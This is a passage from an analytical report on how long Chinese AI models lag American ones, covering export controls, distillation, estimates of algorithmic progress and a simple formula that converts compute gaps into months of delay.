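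The lag can also be much longer in one field than in another. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the American models 28.5. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to compare capabilities, so ordinary users would get less help from those models than the results suggest.

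The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. A government that wants to keep hacking tools from a rival should measure the lag in hacking specifically, because a general index could make the rival look closer in hacking than it is.

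### Forecasts of a longer lag

In late November 2026, news reports began to warn of a nine-month lag. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) linked the lag to export controls, Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure seems to come from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

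According to a summary of that article by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, DeepSeek researchers thought in internal discussions in October that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely. Their estimate concerns access to American models' answers. It also predates the November rule on renting chips abroad, and no account explains how the researchers reached it. They know the Chinese industry well, so their judgment deserves some weight, but it is poor evidence of what chip controls will do.

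The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter. It also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new limits on compute could push that release into 2027.

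Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot always had the best Chinese model, and each one came out five months behind. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from five months to 11 before the next model arrived, and average eight. With a year between releases, it would reach 17 months and average 11. The increase would be smaller if other Chinese companies released strong models in between. Z.AI has already released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three to four times the size.

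### Separating the controls from other causes

None of these measurements shows how much of the lag the controls caused, because there is no good record of Chinese progress without them. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first broad controls, so it can't be used to compare progress before and after them.

Countries that can buy chips freely don't offer a good comparison either. The French company Mistral faces no such controls, yet its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on the ECI, below the 139 scored by DeepSeek-R1, which came out that January. Mistral differs from DeepSeek in money, staff and strategy as well as in access to chips. Its lower score shows that a developer can trail the frontier for reasons other than chip controls, but it doesn't show that the controls were harmless.

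Money is one of those reasons in China too. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese companies' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital, and said start-ups felt it most. If Washington lifted every restriction, some of these companies still could not afford as many chips as their American rivals. Part of the lag would remain, so attributing all of it to the controls would exaggerate their effect.

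Chinese companies also never faced the full force of the controls. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a growing shortage of compute, but stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips have made up for part of it. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and these data centres played a vital role in training Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, The Decoder reports. Kimi K3's short lag is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese companies could do under effective controls.

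Comparing only released models misses part of the gap. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the final version. Fable 5, a public model with almost the same estimated score, came out in June. When a Chinese model matches Fable 5, its lag will be about three and a half months shorter if measured from Fable 5's release rather than from February. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, so comparing releases could miss about another month of the American lead.

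Even a substantial effect from the controls could be too small to see in the lag. In the earlier example from Gan's model, halving the follower's own research lengthened its lag by only about three weeks, while Epoch AI's choice of matching rule moved its estimate of the lag by two months. A stable lag therefore does not show that the controls have failed.

The November 2026 rule could suddenly remove much of China's rented compute, but other changes came at almost the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September, and Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was stopping all sales to China. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed.

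Comparing Chinese companies might help separate the effect of rented chips from that of distillation. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, while Alibaba may depend more on distillation. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and 3.4 million to Moonshot. If Moonshot fell behind Alibaba in 2027, the loss of rented chips would be a likely cause. The test would be rough, because Anthropic's counts cover different periods and only its own models, and because Alibaba is richer and has also trained models abroad.

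## How fast algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to catch up

Better algorithms help explain how Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far less compute. Published estimates of how much these algorithms reduce training compute each year range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. The estimates rest on poor data and measure different things. Some measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, and others measure how much new methods improve a model when its size and data stay fixed.

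### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A follower relies on it to match last year's best American model. Frontier algorithmic progress is the extra capability that better methods give a developer already training the strongest models.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress. A researcher needs only each model's release date, training compute and test score to find the least compute any model used to reach a given score at each date. Measuring frontier progress means comparing today's best model with one that nobody built, such as a model trained with 2020 methods and 2026 compute. Researchers usually estimate the gap by training small models with old and new methods and extrapolating.

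Catch-up is probably faster, partly because the first developer to reach a capability often gets there by adding compute before finding the most efficient method. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Later developers also know that the capability is achievable, and often have some idea how to achieve it.

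Followers can also train on the answers of the model they want to match, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, but a follower doesn't have to train the model it learns from. Distillation helps the leader much less, because it has no stronger model to learn from.

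Researchers express reductions like these as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new method needs 20, the new method's gain is fivefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), so that a model trained with the new method on C/f(C) operations performs as well as one trained with the old method on C. This definition allows the gain to differ between small and large training runs, whereas most estimates assume it is the same for both.

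### Estimates from released models

The best-known estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Ho and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or by a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that has taught recent models to reason.

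The estimate is also very uncertain. A recalculation with newer data gave a 95 per cent range of 1.5x to 64x a year. More fundamentally, Parker Whitfill has pointed out that the statistical model assumed all developers had equally good algorithms at any one time. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's later review of the field, accepts that this could distort the result badly and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

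Scher (2025) used a more direct method on models released between 2023 and 2025. For each capability level, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and used the slope to estimate the yearly reduction in compute. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels is about 60x a year, while the median across levels is 16x. Scher's best guess was 20x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 200x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3x to 60x.

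Each line rests on only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the result enormously. At one capability level, the method gave 30,000x a year. In an even more extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in training compute every month would be 5¹², or over 200 million-fold, a year. xAI had probably trained Grok 4 inefficiently, which made it easy to match with less compute even though algorithms had not improved fivefold in that month.

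The method also picks the model with the lowest estimated training compute at each level, so a model is more likely to end up on the line if its compute was underestimated. Many newer models also use more compute per answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use without removing it. Developers may also have tuned newer models for the tests. These problems suggest that 60x is too high for general capabilities, though it may still describe how quickly a follower can match an inefficiently trained model on a popular benchmark.

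Even with the same measure of capability, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the method. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate again in 2025, using Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Their main method gave 6x a year, a simpler regression gave 20x, and a version of Scher's method gave a central estimate of 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

In February 2026, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all stages of training was 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x. The *International AI Safety Report* gives 2x to 6x a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, though the main estimate was for the compute needed to run models, not to train them.

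Some evidence points to slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also described newer ones well. The best attainable score for the same compute rose consistently only in mathematics. If the compute needed for a given score had fallen tenfold every year, newer models should have scored well above the old curves on most tasks, except where scores were already close to the maximum.

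Ho also has doubts about such fast rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10x a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of the difference and that some methods became more valuable as developers trained larger models.

### Estimates from experiments

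Experiments can separate these causes, though so far only with small models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same data and the same eight chips, and the model's size barely changes, so faster times have to come from better methods. Gundlach finds that the progress is equivalent to cutting the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. A rough allowance for better data raises this to 2.2. Some of the methods probably work only on small models, as the contest's founder has acknowledged.

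Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data directly by training small models on different combinations of a public training recipe and a public text collection from each period between 2019 and 2025. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it roughly 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57x a year. Multiplying the two separate reductions would give 44-fold, so combining separate estimates can exaggerate progress.

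Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and argues that much of the supposed progress in algorithms is something else. Apart from the transformer, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method have saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

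6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (more efficient use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes, who has never trained a large language model, presents these factors as guesses. Excluding the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9x a year.

Byrnes's critique is a good reason to doubt that researchers find major new algorithms every year. It is a weaker objection to fast catch-up, because a follower benefits just as much from a better dataset or a stronger teacher model as from a new learning method.

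| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 8 months |
| Scher (2025), weighted average | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023 to 2025 | 60x | 2 months |
| Scher (2025), median | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023 to 2025 | 16x | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Judgment covering all stages of training | 10x | 4 months |
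| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data and size | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data | 1.57x | 18 months |

The experiments leave out distillation and most of the training that teaches models to reason. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests to the first reasoning models. The figures in the bottom rows of the table are therefore probably too low for catch-up, and Scher's weighted average is probably too high. Epoch AI's 10x is a reasonable middle figure, but the evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than its 2x to 50x.

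### Compute and algorithms in 809 models

A saving of 10x a year would make old capabilities cheap very quickly. Whether algorithms also decide who has the best model is a separate question. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, address both questions with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They fit the equation

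ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent. The period term measures how much better models became for everyone at a given level of compute. The developer term measures how much better one company's models are than those of small developers. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model.

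Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds. After allowing for compute and developer, models released in July 2024 or later have log-odds 0.69 higher than those released before October 2023. This difference is equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute. If the gain came between the midpoints of the two periods, about 19 months apart, shared progress was roughly 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

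The compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell much faster. Google's Flan-UL2 reached 15 per cent on the adjusted scale with about 10²³·¹ operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to that reduction. When Mertens and colleagues also included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

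The first model in the data to reach this score dates from January 2023, 26 months before the data end. Over that period, a 50-fold fall is about 6x a year and an 8,000-fold fall is about 60x a year. The choice of developers can therefore account for most of the difference between a moderate and a very fast estimate of catch-up. The higher figure may describe what someone could achieve on this test, but a score of 15 per cent is far too low to show how quickly a follower could match a frontier model.

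Compute explains most of the performance of frontier models. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the first model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent.

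| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The components in the table add to 2.6 because of rounding. More compute was enough to explain the whole improvement. A 7.5-fold saving in compute is large for a developer trying to match an old model, but small next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

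The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute and developer. Comparing Llama 2 with a model that used so much compute makes compute look especially important. The result might have been different a few months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model that it had probably trained with less compute.

The data also leave out ten reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues could not count the compute these models use while answering. When these models were included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Training compute for most closed models, including GPT-4.5, is an outsider's estimate. Removing the models with the most uncertain estimates did not change the main pattern.

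Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on one other test of difficult mathematics problems. Shared progress produced an 11-fold gain there, compared with 7.5-fold in the original analysis, and compute explained 73 to 75 per cent of performance at the frontier. The result is therefore good evidence about ordinary language models up to March 2025, but much weaker evidence about the reasoning models that American and Chinese companies have competed over since.

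### Why the same method can save more in larger runs

Mertens and colleagues, like most researchers, assume that a better method cuts compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a model to measure how much it contributes. Most parts cut the compute needed by less than twofold. The LSTM was the leading design for language models before the transformer, and replacing it with a modern transformer that included all the tested improvements cut compute only 7.9-fold in small training runs. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, but the combined saving was smaller because improvements often overlap. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100-fold,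 far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. They measured each model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, and subtracted the part that no model could remove. The remaining loss followed a power law:

remaining loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows.

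To cut the remaining loss by a tenth, a developer needs 4.8 times as much compute with an LSTM but only 3.1 times as much with a transformer. Each such cut therefore increases the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 1.55. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Reducing the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about three cuts of a tenth:

7.9 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.55 ≈ 29

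At the stricter target, the transformer needs 29 times less compute. The same transformer was used in both measurements, and it saves more at the stricter target only because the training runs are larger.

By extending these curves to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for an improvement of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x |
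| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x |
| All other changes combined | 2.6x |

The better balance came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making large models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. The gain from this correction also grows with scale. Together, these two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement over the whole period might have been just 20-fold.

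These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, while the largest models of 2023 had hundreds of billions or more. Gundlach and colleagues extended curves measured at around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations out to more than 10²². If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or almost 36,000-fold, respectively. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if researchers spent as much time tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

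Some of the apparent yearly progress may therefore come from growing compute. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer, developers could still have trained larger models each year. Those models would have seemed to become more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but would have shown no algorithmic progress compared with earlier transformers. A follower that cannot enlarge its training runs would miss most of that apparent progress.

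### What a follower with less compute gains

A follower with less compute can gain less from a method than the leader does, even if it knows the method equally well. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a method that cuts the compute the leader needs by a factor of 100 would cut it by a factor of about 40 for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower still gains a great deal, but its performance falls further behind the leader's. Its remaining loss would be 17 per cent higher than the leader's if both used LSTMs, and 24 per cent higher if both switched to transformers.

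*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a deliberately extreme version of this effect, in which a developer's compute limits how good an algorithm it can use. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms the developer can use. With algorithms of quality 10, the leader reaches a capability of 1,000 and the follower reaches 100. If both developers then learn algorithms of quality 50, the leader reaches 5,000, but the follower stays at 100 because it has too little compute to use anything better than quality 10.

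Real methods probably don't have such a sharp limit, and both countries adopted the transformer long ago. The effect of chip controls now depends on whether newer methods also favour large training runs, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that two important ones do.

The mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek and many other developers use, saves compute by activating only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving as a constant twofold gain. Forethought, a research organisation, cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

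The other is the training that teaches models to reason by rewarding correct answers. A model has to find some correct answers before rewards can reinforce them, so this training works poorly on weak models. Forethought thinks its benefits probably grow with scale, though nobody has measured this well. Even if they do, DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that Chinese companies may already train models large enough to get much of the benefit.

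Better data may instead favor developers with less compute. Patel and Han think that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Very large models can absorb much more text, so strict filtering may leave them with too little. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped when compute was limited but did harm once there was enough of it. If better data produced most of the recent reductions in the compute needed, a follower might gain as much as the leader or more.

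A chip shortage could also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that developers with a long-term limit on compute might keep getting more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Most past progress came while compute was growing quickly, so it may understate what a large, well-funded industry could achieve under such a limit.

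### When algorithms would be the main driver of catch-up

Algorithms account for most of a follower's progress when its algorithmic efficiency grows faster than its compute. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If a follower's compute grew at that pace, its algorithmic efficiency would have to grow more than 5x a year for algorithms to contribute more than compute.

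| Algorithmic progress | Share of growth due to algorithms if compute grows 5x a year | Share if compute grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year | 23% | 40% |
| 3x a year | 41% | 61% |
| 10x a year | 59% | 77% |

The shares of progress credited to algorithms and compute are logarithmic, and they assume that each method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and chip controls slow the growth of the follower's compute from 5x to 2x a year, algorithms become the main driver of its progress, but its total progress falls from 15x to 6x a year. Heavy reliance on algorithms can therefore be a sign that the controls are working.

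Algorithms can make up for missing chips only if the compute savings also extend beyond benchmarks to the abilities that governments care about. Faster progress on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones would suggest that they don't. The savings must also be available in training runs of the follower's size, which seems likely for better data and distillation but less likely for new designs that resemble the transformer.

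To close the gap with a leader that is also advancing, the follower would have to improve its efficiency faster than the leader does, by more than enough to offset any slower growth in its compute. If both countries' compute grew at the same rate, but efficiency improved 10x a year for the follower and 5x for the leader, a tenfold gap in effective compute would shrink to fivefold after a year.

Distillation is the most plausible source of such a difference, since it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it could make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it entirely. But distillation cannot take a follower far beyond the model it learns from, so catching up this way becomes harder to sustain as the follower approaches the frontier.

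There is little sign that Chinese developers' own methods give them an efficiency advantage. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Alibaba's Qwen models get about seven times as much, compared with about six times for Google and ten for OpenAI. The margins of error are wide enough that the true order could be different, and the comparison excludes reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1.

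## Turning a compute gap into months of delay

A short formula can convert a compute gap into months of delay. It is a simplified illustration, not a published estimate, but it shows how much each factor matters.

### The lag behind a moving frontier

Let R be the compute gap, the leader's training compute divided by the follower's. Assume that both sides' training compute grows at rate g_C, algorithms improve at rate g_A, and the follower gets each new method d years after the leader. The rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so compute that grows fivefold a year has g_C = ln 5, or about 1.61. Logarithms turn the multiplication in effective compute into addition.

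The follower's smaller training runs put it ln R behind the leader. Its methods are also d years old, which puts it a further g_A × d behind. The leader's effective compute grows by g_C + g_A each year. Dividing the whole distance by the leader's speed gives the time since the leader was where the follower is now:

lag = (ln R + g_A × d) / (g_C + g_A)

If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, both in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leader's effective compute grows 15x a year. With a sevenfold compute gap and no delay in algorithmic knowledge, the rival trails the leader by ln 7 ÷ ln 15 = 0.72 years, or about 8.6 months. Doubling the compute gap adds ln 2 ÷ ln 15 years, or about 3.1 months, to the lag. Each month of delay in algorithmic knowledge adds about 0.4 months.

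| Algorithmic progress | Lag from a 7x gap | Added by doubling the gap | Added by each month of knowledge delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year | 11.2 months | 4.0 months | 0.2 months |
| 3x a year | 8.6 months | 3.1 months | 0.4 months |
| 10x a year | 6.0 months | 2.1 months | 0.6 months |

A sevenfold gap in the compute used for training runs is a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI calculated in January 2025 that the training compute of top Chinese models, growing 2.9x a year, would take about two years to reach the level of top models elsewhere. That implies a gap of about 8x, while another way of fitting the same data implies about 6.5x.

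The follower's lag is a weighted average of the time since the leader's training runs were the size of the follower's and the age of the follower's methods, d. If compute grows 5x a year, the first delay is about 14.5 months. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, algorithms supply 41 per cent of the leader's progress, so the compute delay has a weight of 59 per cent and d has a weight of 41 per cent. If it grows 10x a year, d has a weight of 59 per cent and the compute delay 41 per cent. Faster algorithmic progress therefore means that limiting the follower's compute delays it less, while limiting its access to knowledge delays it more.

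Doubling the compute gap lengthens the lag as much as delaying the rival's knowledge of new algorithms by ln 2 ÷ g_A. That delay is 7.6 months if algorithms improve 3x a year, but only 3.6 months if they improve 10x a year. At the faster rate, keeping methods secret for three months would set the rival back nearly as much as halving its chips.

Faster progress shortens the follower's lag but doesn't shrink the difference between the models. With a sevenfold compute gap and no knowledge delay, the leader always has seven times the follower's effective compute, whether the lag is six months or nine.

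### Checking the formula against other estimates

The estimate of 8.6 months is close to the average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models from 2023 to 2025, but it leaves out any delay in knowledge. Epoch AI points out that even if a company understood a rival's new method on the day of release, it would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. With a three-month delay, the estimate is 9.8 months if algorithms improve 3x a year and 7.7 months if they improve 10x. The 10x estimate is closer to the measured lag, but this is weak evidence that algorithms improve that fast, because distillation could also explain why the lag is shorter than the formula implies.

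Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives a shorter lead, about ten months if algorithmic progress is 3x a year and seven if it is 10x. The lead would be one to two years only if the leader's effective compute grew just 3x to 10x a year, or if new methods reached China at least four months late.

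The formula suggests that tighter controls would cause a modest delay in Rhodium Group's scenarios. Robust enforcement doubles the 2027 compute gap from 6x to 12x, which would delay Chinese developers by about three months at 3x a year and two at 10x. By 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints, the gap is 17x under robust enforcement and 5x under the transactional policy. The wider gap would add 5.4 months of delay at 3x a year and 3.8 at 10x. These figures assume that the gap in training compute changes in proportion to the national totals.

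### A lower level of compute and slower growth

A policy that halves the follower's compute once, and leaves its growth alone, adds 3.1 months to the lag and then nothing more. A policy that slows the growth of the follower's compute makes R larger every year, so the lag keeps growing. If the follower's compute grows at a lower rate g_F, the lag lengthens each year by

(g_C − g_F) / (g_C + g_A) years

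Epoch AI found that the training compute of the top ten Chinese language models grew 2.9x a year from late 2021 to January 2025, compared with 4.8x for models from elsewhere. That difference adds 2.3 months to China's lag each year if algorithms improve 3x a year, or 1.6 months if they improve 10x. The result depends on how Epoch AI fits the trends. Another fit gives growth rates of 3.5x and 4.3x, which would add only about one month a year. Chinese growth slowed in October 2021, a year before the first broad controls, so the controls cannot have caused the initial slowdown.

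An increase of one or two months a year would be hard to see in a measured lag that has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed roughly the same and that the capability gap has therefore changed little, as the formula predicts for a constant R.

Controls can also slow the growth of a rival's compute by denying it better chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides the fivefold yearly growth in training compute into 3.57x from higher spending and 1.4x from chips that do more work per dollar. A follower that matched the leader's spending growth but could buy no better chips would fall 1.5 months further behind each year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) projected that a developer limited to export-compliant chips would pay roughly ten times as much to train a model by 2027, if the 2024 limits stayed in place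 and worked perfectly.

Most chip controls restrict new purchases but don't remove installed chips, so the compute gap they create grows gradually. If a follower's stock would have grown from 1 unit to 5 in a year and controls halve its purchases, it buys 2 units instead of 4 and ends the year with 3. This adds 2.3 months to its lag. If its purchases are also halved in the second year, it ends that year with 13 units instead of 25, and the added lag rises to 2.9 months. The added lag never exceeds 3.1 months if purchases stay halved, because the stock approaches half the size it would have had and its growth returns to the normal pace.

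A fixed cap on the performance of the chips a rival may buy, or on the number it may buy each year, widens the gap for as long as the leader keeps buying more or better chips. Domestic production or smuggling can offset the cap, but the rival has to expand them every year to keep the lag constant.

### Waiting for a fixed capability

When a government mainly wants to keep one capability from a rival, the date the rival reaches it matters more than the rival's lag behind the leader.

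Suppose the leader trained a model with ten units of compute, and export controls limit the follower to one unit. The follower can train an equivalent model once algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes ln 10 ÷ g years, where g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

| Catch-up algorithmic progress | Wait with compute frozen | Wait if the follower's compute grows 2.9x a year | Added to the frozen wait by halving compute again |
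|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2.1 years | 13 months | 7.6 months |
| 10x a year | 1 year | 8 months | 3.6 months |
| 60x a year | 7 months | 5 months | 2.0 months |

The third column uses the compute growth rate Epoch AI found for top Chinese models. If algorithms improve 3x a year, freezing compute nearly doubles the wait, but at 60x a year it adds less than two months. Compute limits can still delay a rival from reaching a fixed target when algorithms improve quickly, though not by much.

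Limits on knowledge have a larger effect here than in the race against a moving frontier. A follower with frozen compute can progress only through better methods, so each month's delay in getting them adds a full month to the wait.

Scharre estimated that hardware-restricted developers could match a given frontier model within two to three years if algorithmic improvements remained widely available. Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months. At that pace, the formula gives a similar delay of 2.2 to 2.5 years for a tenfold compute shortage. Most newer estimates of catch-up progress are faster, so the same shortage would now cause a shorter delay.

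The fixed-target calculation needs a catch-up rate, which includes distillation and the other shortcuts open to followers. The lag formula needs the rate at which algorithms improve at the frontier, because it divides by the leader's speed. Putting a catch-up rate of 60x a year into the lag formula would make the leader's effective compute grow 300-fold a year and reduce the lag caused by a sevenfold gap to four months. The leader cannot move that fast without those shortcuts. Putting a frontier rate of 3x into the fixed-target calculation is the opposite mistake, and would lead a government to expect two years when it may have one.

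Catch-up rates also depend on which model the follower is trying to match. A commenter on Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that it combined inefficiently trained models, such as Grok 3, with efficient ones, and suggested a separate rate for each. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x a year, while the median stayed at 16x.

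The same commenter still forecast fast catch-up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the commenter expected a model to match its benchmark score within a year using about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction with a range of 4x to 63x. At the central rate, a follower with a tenth of the compute would match the score in 11 months, and the range gives seven to 21 months. The commenter thought the benchmark would overstate progress, so more general capabilities would probably take longer to match.

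### Why efficiency helps both sides

A more efficient algorithm brings old capabilities within the follower's reach and new ones within the leader's. Pilz and colleagues show why with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. On a graph of performance against investment, either improvement moves the curve left and up. The leftward shift, toward lower cost, is called the access effect, and the upward shift is called the performance effect.

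When a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a given capability, the leader has ten times the effective compute that capability required. The fixed-target calculation measures how soon the follower reaches the capability through the access effect, and the lag formula measures how far the leader has advanced by then through the performance effect.

The basic model holds each budget constant, but the leaders' spending has grown quickly, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4. This growth widens their advantage.

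The leader can use the months before the follower reaches a capability to build defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that it could use its stronger model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. In biology, for example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

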